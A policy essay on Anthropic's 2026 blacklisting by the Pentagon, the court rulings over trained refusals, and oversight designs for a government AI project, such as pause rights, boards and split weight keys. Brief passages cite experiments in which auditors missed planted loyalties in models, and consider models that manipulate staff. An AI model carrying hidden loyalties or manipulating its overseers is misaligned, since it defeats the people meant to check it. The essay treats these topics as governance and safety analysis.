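AI companies usually start with a usage policy, which lists purposes customers agree not to use the model for. By January 2026, the policy for Anthropic's Pentagon partners allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But the policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

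Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two prohibitions. The commercial version of Claude comes with software that checks requests as they arrive and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic cannot read the scores or the prompts. The company gave the court evidence that it cannot alter or shut down a model after delivering it, and the government did not rebut that evidence.

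| Supplier's tool | How it limits the customer | What remains on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy in a contract | The customer promises to avoid certain uses | The promise, but the supplier cannot see a breach |
| Monitoring software | It flags or blocks requests | In Claude Gov, a record that Anthropic cannot read |
| Training | The model refuses some requests | The refusals, unless someone retrains the model |
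| Control of updates | The supplier shapes or withholds the next model | The old model, which keeps working |
| Refusal to sell | The customer gets no new models | Any copy the customer already has, which the supplier cannot switch off |

Training a model to refuse certain requests is the most durable of these tools, because the refusals remain wherever the weights are deployed. It is also imprecise, since a request to match a list of names against phone records often gives the model no way to distinguish foreign agents from American protesters. A contract can make that distinction, but enforcing it depends on someone noticing a breach.

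An Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor, questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the Pentagon identified no step the company took to stop it. The Pentagon still gave the remark as a reason for distrust. A supplier that cannot see the network its model runs on can learn of a breach only by asking, from the press or from a whistleblower, so punishing suppliers for asking weakens every usage policy.

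Updates give a supplier leverage, but it works slowly. Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, and they could keep the old one if they disliked the change. But models become outdated within months, so a customer that keeps an old one soon has a less capable model than the newest available.

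### From contract to blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, in talks about adding Claude to the GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

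Anthropic gave different reasons for its limits on weapons and surveillance. On weapons, Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. That objection could disappear as models improve. On surveillance, he argued that AI enables practices that existing law was not written to address, and a better model would make that problem worse.

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 then ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the wording. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep compromised technology out of government systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on directing private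 industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government's personnel office blocked Claude that day, and within a week the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons had issued stop-work orders.

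On 2 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, signed the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. The next day Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two procurement laws. Anthropic was the first US company publicly given this designation, according to *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

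### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts. The laws look alike but define a supply chain risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct it covers | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, data extraction, or other manipulation |
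| Reach | Pentagon contracts for national security systems | Pentagon contracts, and possibly civilian agencies after a further review |
| Result | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026: unlawful | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, not at openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He declared that no milder measure would work, but the record contained no discussion of any. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth relied instead on one by Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the time.

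That assessment was a four-page memo written after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. It warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings a customer cannot inspect. It also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic.

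Judge Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. Part of her evidence was that by April officials were discussing how to work with the company on its new model, Mythos, which would be strange if they expected sabotage. But she did not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic, and her preliminary order of March (Lin, 2026) had also left the Pentagon free to switch to other providers.

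The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

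In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. They resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Under this reading, the supplier's motive is irrelevant. The majority could therefore accept Lin's reading of section 3252 and still rule for the government under section 4713.

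The majority relied on Claude's refusals of requests from government researchers and on a disagreement between Anthropic and the Pentagon about whether the contract allowed a particular overseas operation. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic was able and willing to train Claude to enforce the contract's limits itself, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

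This is weak evidence for such a serious fear. The refusals apparently occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded as undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to the operation. The government had also abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, so the majority relied on the original training and on possible updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

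Testing a model before approval may not find everything its developer put in it. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments with planted loyalties, auditors who could only exchange text with a model nearly always missed the loyalties. The Pentagon could raise this in reply, but the concern applies to every AI supplier and doesn't explain why the Pentagon excluded only one.

The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI. It also found that prompt notice and a later chance to object were enough. Refusing a term explains why a buyer would go elsewhere, but it explains much less well why the government would try to stop other companies from using Claude in work unrelated to defence. Only the California case involved that wider ban.

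Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought section 4713 also required malicious intent, because Congress wrote it to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage. She did not think Congress meant it to cover a US company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the ruling a contractor must "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

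Henderson's warning is convincing, though the words "any person" give the majority some support. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, ordinary training and safety guardrails can now count as manipulation if they risk disrupting what the government wants to do. Trained refusals, the limits that survive best on a classified network, are therefore also the ones that most expose a supplier to exclusion. A developer of law-following AI would run the same risk unless the government had agreed to the refusals in advance.

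Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

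The exclusion remains in effect but is narrower than Hegseth announced. Contractors may generally use Claude in work unrelated to their Pentagon contracts. Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon had not yet posted the formal order in the government's contracting database, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly.

### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its public account of the deal listed limits that sound similar to Anthropic's, ruling out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the contract language it published allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the model from directing weapons independently only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every shot, so this clause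 adds little to the Pentagon's own rules. OpenAI said the contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing, which would give the clause some value if Hegseth later loosened them.

After criticism, OpenAI announced an additional clause against intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. The word "intentionally" limits the clause, because a system that searches foreign communications can collect a great deal about Americans without anyone intending it.

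OpenAI also said it would host the models in the cloud, run its own safety software and involve employees with security clearances. If that works as described, OpenAI has more technical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater". He is a competitor who had just lost the business, and outsiders cannot easily check his judgement or OpenAI's description. But safety software that can refuse a request could also fail in battle, and the Pentagon did not treat OpenAI as a supply chain risk. This suggests that officials cared more about the contract term than the technical danger.

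Google's position has changed the most. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, it decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage, and pledged not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that pledge in February 2025 and signed a Pentagon contract five months later. Its May 2026 agreement for classified networks is for "lawful operational use", as are those of the other seven companies. In February 2026, Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns.

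### Who should decide

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, sets out the government's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no harm.

This is a strong argument. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and another company might forbid uses that most citizens support, such as missile defence. Soldiers also need to know before a battle what their tools will do. Michael said that in a December meeting Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. Lin's order describes this as an offer to relax the limits, not a demand to approve operations. Even so, a commander under attack should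 not have to call a company for an exception.

The argument is weaker where it relies on an assumed meaning of "lawful". The executive's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, often in secret, and the defence secretary can rewrite Directive 3000.09. Surveillance law also has gaps. US agencies can buy some location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such records into profiles of millions of people. Elections are a poor check on secret programmes because voters don't know about them.

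A supplier can also turn down a job without a theory of democracy to justify it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider, and Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions. After the April ruling, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (Newsmax). He is right, but that doesn't mean a company must sell its product for every military purpose, or that the government may punish one that won't.

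Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, has argued that Congress should set the rules for military AI, rather than the Pentagon or a company. A statute would bind the military whichever supplier it used, and elected legislators would have written it. The bills now in Congress would do more to keep weapons under human control than to protect people from domestic surveillance, where Anthropic thought the law was most outdated. Congress could also amend section 4713 to require malicious intent, so that the Pentagon could still stop buying from a supplier that refused its terms but could not label it a security threat for refusing.

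### What leverage remains when a rival will sell

Palantir took over work on Maven after Google left, and Claude later ran inside Palantir's version of the system. After the Pentagon dropped Claude, most of its classified work had moved to other suppliers by September, by Michael's estimate. Anthropic's refusal delayed and inconvenienced the Pentagon but did not leave it without AI.

AI companies can prevent a government from using AI for a particular purpose only if every capable supplier refuses. If four companies could provide a suitable model, and each independently had a 90% chance of refusing, there would still be a 34% chance that at least one would sell. The companies could agree to refuse, but such an agreement between competitors might break antitrust law.

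A supplier has more leverage while its model is clearly better than the others. Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". In April, news outlets reported that the NSA had begun using Mythos, weeks after Trump had ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. But such a lead may last only months, and the government has other ways to apply pressure, such as the export control order it used to shut down Anthropic's models for nineteen days.

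A company also needs to be able to afford the lost business. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, a figure no court has confirmed. But in November 2026 it raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The Pentagon contract had been worth at most 0.25% of that. A smaller company, or one that sold mainly to the military, might have had to accept the Pentagon's terms.

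Few people can train a frontier model, so employees may be harder to replace than suppliers, and a developer has reason to listen when they object. Google's staff pushed the company out of Maven, and in 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. However, most employees cannot find out what the military does with their model on a classified network.

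## Oversight boards and divided authority in a government AI project

If a government trained its own frontier models, most checks on it would have to come from inside the state. Legislators would need to set them up early, because a leader who already controls the most capable AI has little reason to accept new limits.

### Routes to a government project

The federal government could start with a priority contract under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make a company accept a defence order and fill it ahead of other work. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the act against Anthropic, so the courts did not have to decide whether it could force the company to supply Claude without its restrictions. Federal rules normally let a company turn down an order for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that it had never made a Claude without trained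 refusals, although the government could have replied that it wanted the existing model under a different contract.

The act could also give the government control of computing power. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out that it covers the distribution of materials, services and facilities. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of mental work.) Without owning any part of an AI company, the government could claim so many chips and data centres that nobody else could train a frontier model. She thinks a literal reading allows this but notes that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. One obstacle is that before controlling the general market for a material, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government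 cannot otherwise get what it needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. Advanced chips might meet that test, but a claim that the military needs nearly all of them would be harder to defend.

A government can also take a stake in a company. BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes* notes that the Trump administration has acquired 10% of the chipmaker Intel and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel. The golden share, which the government obtained as a condition of approving U.S. Steel's sale to Nippon Steel, lets the president veto decisions such as moving the company's headquarters. A similar share in an AI developer could include a veto over who receives a model or where the company stores its weights.

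Outright seizure would face the greatest legal difficulty. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most American steel mills to prevent a strike. Within two months the Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that he had no power to do this without authorisation from Congress. Congress could authorise the nationalisation of an AI company, but the constitution would require fair compensation, and the leading developers are among the largest businesses in the world. Building its own project would be legally simpler for the government. Trump's June memorandum allows that in some cases, and the AI infrastructure money he has requested could help pay for it. The state would still have to recruit people who can train a frontier model.

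Officials say they don't want to own the AI companies. When an interviewer asked Emil Michael in September about government stakes in AI firms, he said "I hope not". Adam Thierer sees the calls for state control as a reaction that every major technological revolution produces, in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026). Ackerman disagrees in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction that a few very rich men should not hold. A serious attack or accident could quickly change officials' minds about ownership.

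### Whether one project would be safer than several

Supporters of a single project can argue that it would be more secure. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND research which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their model weights. If each of four companies has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year, there is a 34% chance of at least one theft. A single well-guarded project with a 5% chance would be a large improvement, although a successful theft might expose all of the country's best work at once.

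A single project would also end the race between American companies. In 2025 Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A government project could set one standard for when to stop, and no domestic competitor would carry on after it did. The racing model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this argument, since teams in the model take more care when they have fewer rivals.

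Merging American AI companies into a single state project could improve safety at home, but China would still be in the race, and its government might find a state project more threatening than a group of companies. Greater enmity makes the race more dangerous, so a merger that alarmed Beijing enough could undo much of the safety gain.

A single government project would weaken domestic checks, because legislators and courts could no longer turn to a competing developer's model. Its mistakes would also spread further, because a flaw in one model could affect every agency that used it. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks.

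Security is a weaker reason to merge AI companies than it appears, because the government can help them protect their weights without owning them. Racing between domestic companies is a better reason, but binding safety rules for all developers could also reduce racing, and would leave several organisations able to check one another. A government would have a good case for a merger only if such rules had failed or there was no time to try them.

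### Safety features for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features in case the US centralises development, but takes no position on whether it should. She bases them on interviews with experts and on practice in dangerous industries. They cover how to pass on warnings, how to pause, a governing board, audits, planning for international crises, research into verifying treaties, and limits on AI that does AI research.

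Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed capability, and each time "effective compute" grew by a set amount. Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as well as extra processing. In 2025, OpenAI's framework called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Those rules would have produced six, three and two rounds of tests respectively while effective compute grew by a factor of 64.

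Urgent warnings would go through a system like CRITIC, which the US created in 1959 to alert the president to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff with less urgent concerns could use a procedure modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear power. A three-person panel from outside the employee's chain of command would hear the case. A colleague could present it to keep the employee anonymous, and the employee could appeal.

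Any member of the technical staff could briefly halt a training run. The request would go to one designated senior colleague, who would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who asked for the pause might have to justify it within an hour. A longer pause would need approval from more senior people, and the board would make the final decision. Toyota's factories similarly let any worker stop the production line.

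Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that a saboteur could abuse this power to stop training, and suggests that staff could instead file requests for rapid review. Honest mistakes would waste little time. If 1,000 people each raised one false alarm every ten years, an invented rate, the project would have 100 one-hour pauses a year and lose about 1% of its running time. Someone who repeatedly stopped training would soon attract attention.

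The board would also have to approve a model before its main training run, before the further training that shapes its behaviour, before staff use it internally, and before it gets access to more systems or data. At each checkpoint, the developers would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe in a particular setting. The NRC already asks reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown is expected less than once in 10,000 years. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody could yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and that the project would therefore probably have to pause. A pause would put the board under severe pressure, since the government would most likely have created the project to get ahead of a rival.

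One proposal calls for a board of civilian technical experts with binding powers granted by Congress. One of its models is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. But the Energy Department must only respond to that board's recommendations and does not have to follow them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is closer to the proposal because its five commissioners can make binding rules.

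Other groups would work below the board. An audit team, possibly under a special inspector general like the one Congress created for Afghan reconstruction, would look for failures in the safety work. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the people measuring the risk would not also decide whether to take it. A geopolitics division would track rivals and prepare for emergencies, including theft of model weights and a power grab inside the project. The board would also limit the authority of AI systems in the project's research.

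Hastings-Woodhouse deliberately leaves the concentration of power out of her study. She accordingly limits the board's remit to technical safety as far as possible, partly to keep the board itself from becoming too powerful. A model that reliably obeyed only the president could pass every checkpoint, because it would be under control. The features she describes would do much more to prevent an accident than to stop a leader from misusing a model that worked well.

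### Dividing control over training, release and use

A government could reduce that danger by giving different bodies control over training a model, releasing it and using it. An expert board would approve training. Another body would decide who receives access, and would ensure that Congress and the courts had it as well as the president. Agencies would decide how to use the model within their own legal powers, and would need a judge's warrant for intrusive surveillance. Users would reach the model over a secure network and never hold the weights, so they could not retrain it to remove its refusals. A plotter would then need help from people in several organisations.

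In the US, Congress cannot simply appoint some board members. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that congressional leaders could not name members of the Federal Election Commission, because the commission's work included enforcing the law. Congress could instead require the president to choose from lists drawn up by leaders of both parties, with Senate confirmation and staggered terms.

A president might still dismiss members who got in the way. Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2025. In January 2025 he had removed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, leaving it with too few members to do official business. The law creating an AI board should therefore require the project to stop at its next checkpoint if the board lacks a quorum. Otherwise a president could easily remove the check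 by dismissing the board's members.

Outside auditors looking for hidden loyalties would need security clearances and access to the training data and weights. The executive branch grants those clearances, so it could exclude a critic by withdrawing one. Members of Congress are harder to shut out because they do not need clearances to see classified information, but their staff do need them. Davidson and colleagues recommend building technical expertise within the legislature and sharing AI capabilities among several independent groups. A congressional committee with its own access to the project's model could test the government's claims instead of relying on government briefings. Each new point of access would give spies another target, though a secure terminal is much less risky than a second copy of the weights.

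Congress could also give the project's legal authority an expiry date, so that its leaders would have to win a vote to continue. The record of such expiry dates in surveillance law is mixed. Congress let the Patriot Act's power to collect business records lapse in 2020, but it has repeatedly renewed a more valuable programme for collecting foreigners' communications. If the project were winning a race with China, most legislators would probably renew its authority too. The model weights would still work after the authority lapsed, so the law would need to name someone outside the project to take custody of them.

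### What joint approval can and cannot prevent

Suppose, for illustration, that five officials vote on each major decision, and each has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, for example through blackmail or loyalty to a plotter. If a decision needs three approvals, the rule fails when at least three officials are compromised. The probability is 0.81% for exactly three, 0.045% for exactly four and 0.001% for all five, which adds up to about 0.9%, compared with 10% if one official decided alone.

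Requiring more approvals makes a bad decision less likely, but it takes longer and gives compromised officials more power to block good decisions. Suppose five officials start studying a safety case at the same time, need 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 days, and all approve it. A rule requiring three approvals would allow a decision after 3 days, while a rule requiring all five would delay it until day 10.

| Approvals needed | Chance that compromised officials can approve a bad decision | Chance that they can block a good one | Time to a decision |
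|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | 0.001% | 1 day |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% | 3 days |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 8% | 5 days |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% | 10 days |

With four checkpoints for each model, a three-vote rule would add 12 days and a unanimous rule would add 40. Those delays may be acceptable for a training run that lasts months, but not for fixing a software flaw that an enemy is already using. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests simple majorities for reversible decisions and supermajorities for potentially irreversible ones. A decision to stop is usually reversible, so one person should be able to make it, but a restart should require several people.

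The protection depends on the officials being independent. If one leader has a 10% chance of being corrupt and controls three or more of the five officials, the three-vote rule fails 10% of the time, the same as if he decided alone. If he controls only two, a corrupt leader still needs the vote of at least one other official, and the failure rate falls to about 2.8%. Lawmakers should worry less about the size of the board than about whether one person can choose or dismiss a majority of it.

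The project could enforce the vote with software by encrypting the model's weights and splitting the key among the five officials, so that any three parts together would unlock the weights. This would stop a president from getting the model loaded with a single phone call. But the weights have to be decrypted while the model runs, so a technician with enough access to the machines might still copy them.

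### Civilian control of the atomic bomb

The US has put a dangerous technology under a special civilian body before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the wartime bomb project from the army to the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over on 1 January 1947. The commission owned the country's fissile material and the plants that produced it, and private companies worked for it under contract. The president appointed its five full-time members with the Senate's consent and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission could make bombs only with the president's express approval, which he had to renew at least once a year.

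Congress gave the armed forces a liaison committee that could object to the Atomic Energy Commission's decisions and have the dispute taken to the president. It also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Each chamber supplied nine members, at most five of them from one party. The commission had to keep this committee "fully and currently informed", and bills on atomic energy went through it. A small group of legislators therefore had years to build expertise, which members of ordinary committees often lack.

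Civilians kept only partial control of US nuclear weapons. In 1948 President Truman refused the military's request for custody of the bombs, but in 1951, during the Korean War, he transferred nine of them to the air force. By the early 1960s the armed forces held most of the stockpile. President Eisenhower also authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies. The Atomic Energy Commission still designed and built the weapons, but the military no longer had to get most of them from the commission before using them.

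Expert advice did not always prevail. In 1949 the commission's scientific advisers opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and three of the five commissioners agreed with them. Senator Brien McMahon, who had sponsored the 1946 act and chaired the joint committee, pressed Truman to go ahead, and in January 1950 Truman did. The committee was a check on the commission, but it pushed for more weapons. Legislators with access to a secret AI project might demand that it go faster.

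Civilian officials also misused secrecy. In April 1947, an Atomic Energy Commission official told staff to classify documents about human experiments if they might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The commission also had conflicting duties, because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress abolished it in 1974, giving safety regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy three years later. A board that approves AI training should therefore not also run the project or be responsible for its speed.

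Despite these failures, the 1946 act gave Congress more control than it would have had if the army had kept the bomb. A similar arrangement for AI would be harder to maintain, because anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make another, which makes weights harder to track than bombs in a vault.

### The accord and the task force of autumn 2026

By comparison, the arrangements that the White House made in autumn 2026 hardly bind the government at all.

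| | Legal basis | Whom it binds | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission (1946) | Act of Congress | The commission, the armed forces and private industry | The president, the Senate and the joint committee |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary pledge | Six companies, as a matter of honour | Auditors and board committees that the companies choose |
| Super Intelligence Force | Presidential announcement | Nobody outside the government, and it has no stated powers within it | The president and his chief of staff, and Congress through hearings |

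On 29 September President Trump signed the accord with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

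The four layers are sensible, but the companies make most of the choices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common government auditor and sets no single testing method. The signatories will meet regularly to agree standards, which could raise antitrust problems, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The law firm adds that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

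The accord may still have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) points out that such commitments can shape what people come to regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A plaintiff might therefore one day cite the accord in a lawsuit. The companies have also accepted deadlines, which outsiders can at least check. According to iDNES.cz's Czech-language report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), they promised to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and want the independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 and assess compliance.

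Trump signed the accord, but the duties it lists fall on the companies. The accord doesn't limit what agencies may train or how they may use a finished model. Its clause against hacking covers what models do "in unintended ways", so it would not apply to an intelligence agency that used a model to break into a foreign network on purpose. Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Reflection, four of the eight companies with agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks, did not sign.

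On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor of the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The group is to coordinate federal policy and keep the US ahead in AI, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Nothing released before El Cronista published *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* gave the group a role in enforcing the accord.

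Clayton has said that the group will examine existing law and what Congress might do, and has pointed to financial regulators who worked out risk models with banks. Crowell & Moring report that the group has 120 days to write about AI's risks and opportunities, so its report would be due around 1 February 2027. The report could recommend limits on the government, but Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies and Michael is responsible for much of the Pentagon's AI, so both have reasons not to recommend limits on their own work.

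The Justice Department set up a related task force in November to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The threats it names do not include officials who misuse AI. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would put many of the accord's principles into law. Both the act and the accord are aimed at companies, so a binding check on a government project would need a separate statute.

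## International rules and incident channels that already exist

No treaty in force limits how powerful an AI model a state may train, and none deals specifically with military AI. The law of armed conflict still applies, so an army must distinguish soldiers from civilians whatever software it uses. States have also signed voluntary declarations, passed non-binding resolutions at the UN and spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other of dangerous AI incidents.

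| Instrument | States taking part | Main commitment | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration (2023) | 58 by late 2024, including the US but not China or Russia | Review, test and supervise military AI | Use, voluntarily |
| A Coruña declaration (2026) | 35, without the US or China | Keep people responsible for AI weapons | Use, voluntarily |
| UN resolutions on military AI (2024 and 2025) | Large majorities of UN members | Respect existing law and discuss the risks | Nothing new |
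| US and Chinese nuclear statements (2024) | The US and China | Keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control | Use, voluntarily |
| Talks on autonomous weapons | 128 states | Work out an instrument by 2028 | Nothing yet |
| Incident channel (2026) | The US and China | Warn each other of AI incidents | Neither use nor development |

### Declarations on military AI

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and opened a revised text for endorsement that November. States that endorse it agree to check that their military AI is legal, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators, test systems throughout their life cycle, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

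Much of this resembles Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, so the US could endorse the declaration without changing much. It provides for no inspections, and each government judges its own compliance. When Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 created a board that could waive much of the Pentagon's testing procedure, the US did not have to leave the declaration or justify the change to the other 57 states.

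The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. About 60 states, including the US and China, backed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, 61 states endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. The latest summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced a declaration of 20 principles on matters such as human responsibility, chains of command and testing. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed it, and neither the US nor China was among them.

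Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* cites an analyst named Jin, who thinks Washington prefers rules made within its own alliances and wants to keep its options open on autonomous weapons, while Beijing distrusts vague terms such as "responsible use". The complaint is fair, since two armies could apply that term to very different targeting systems. Jin's account of American motives fits the US refusal in 2026 better than it fits the earlier record, because the US had backed both previous summit texts and had opened its own declaration to any state.

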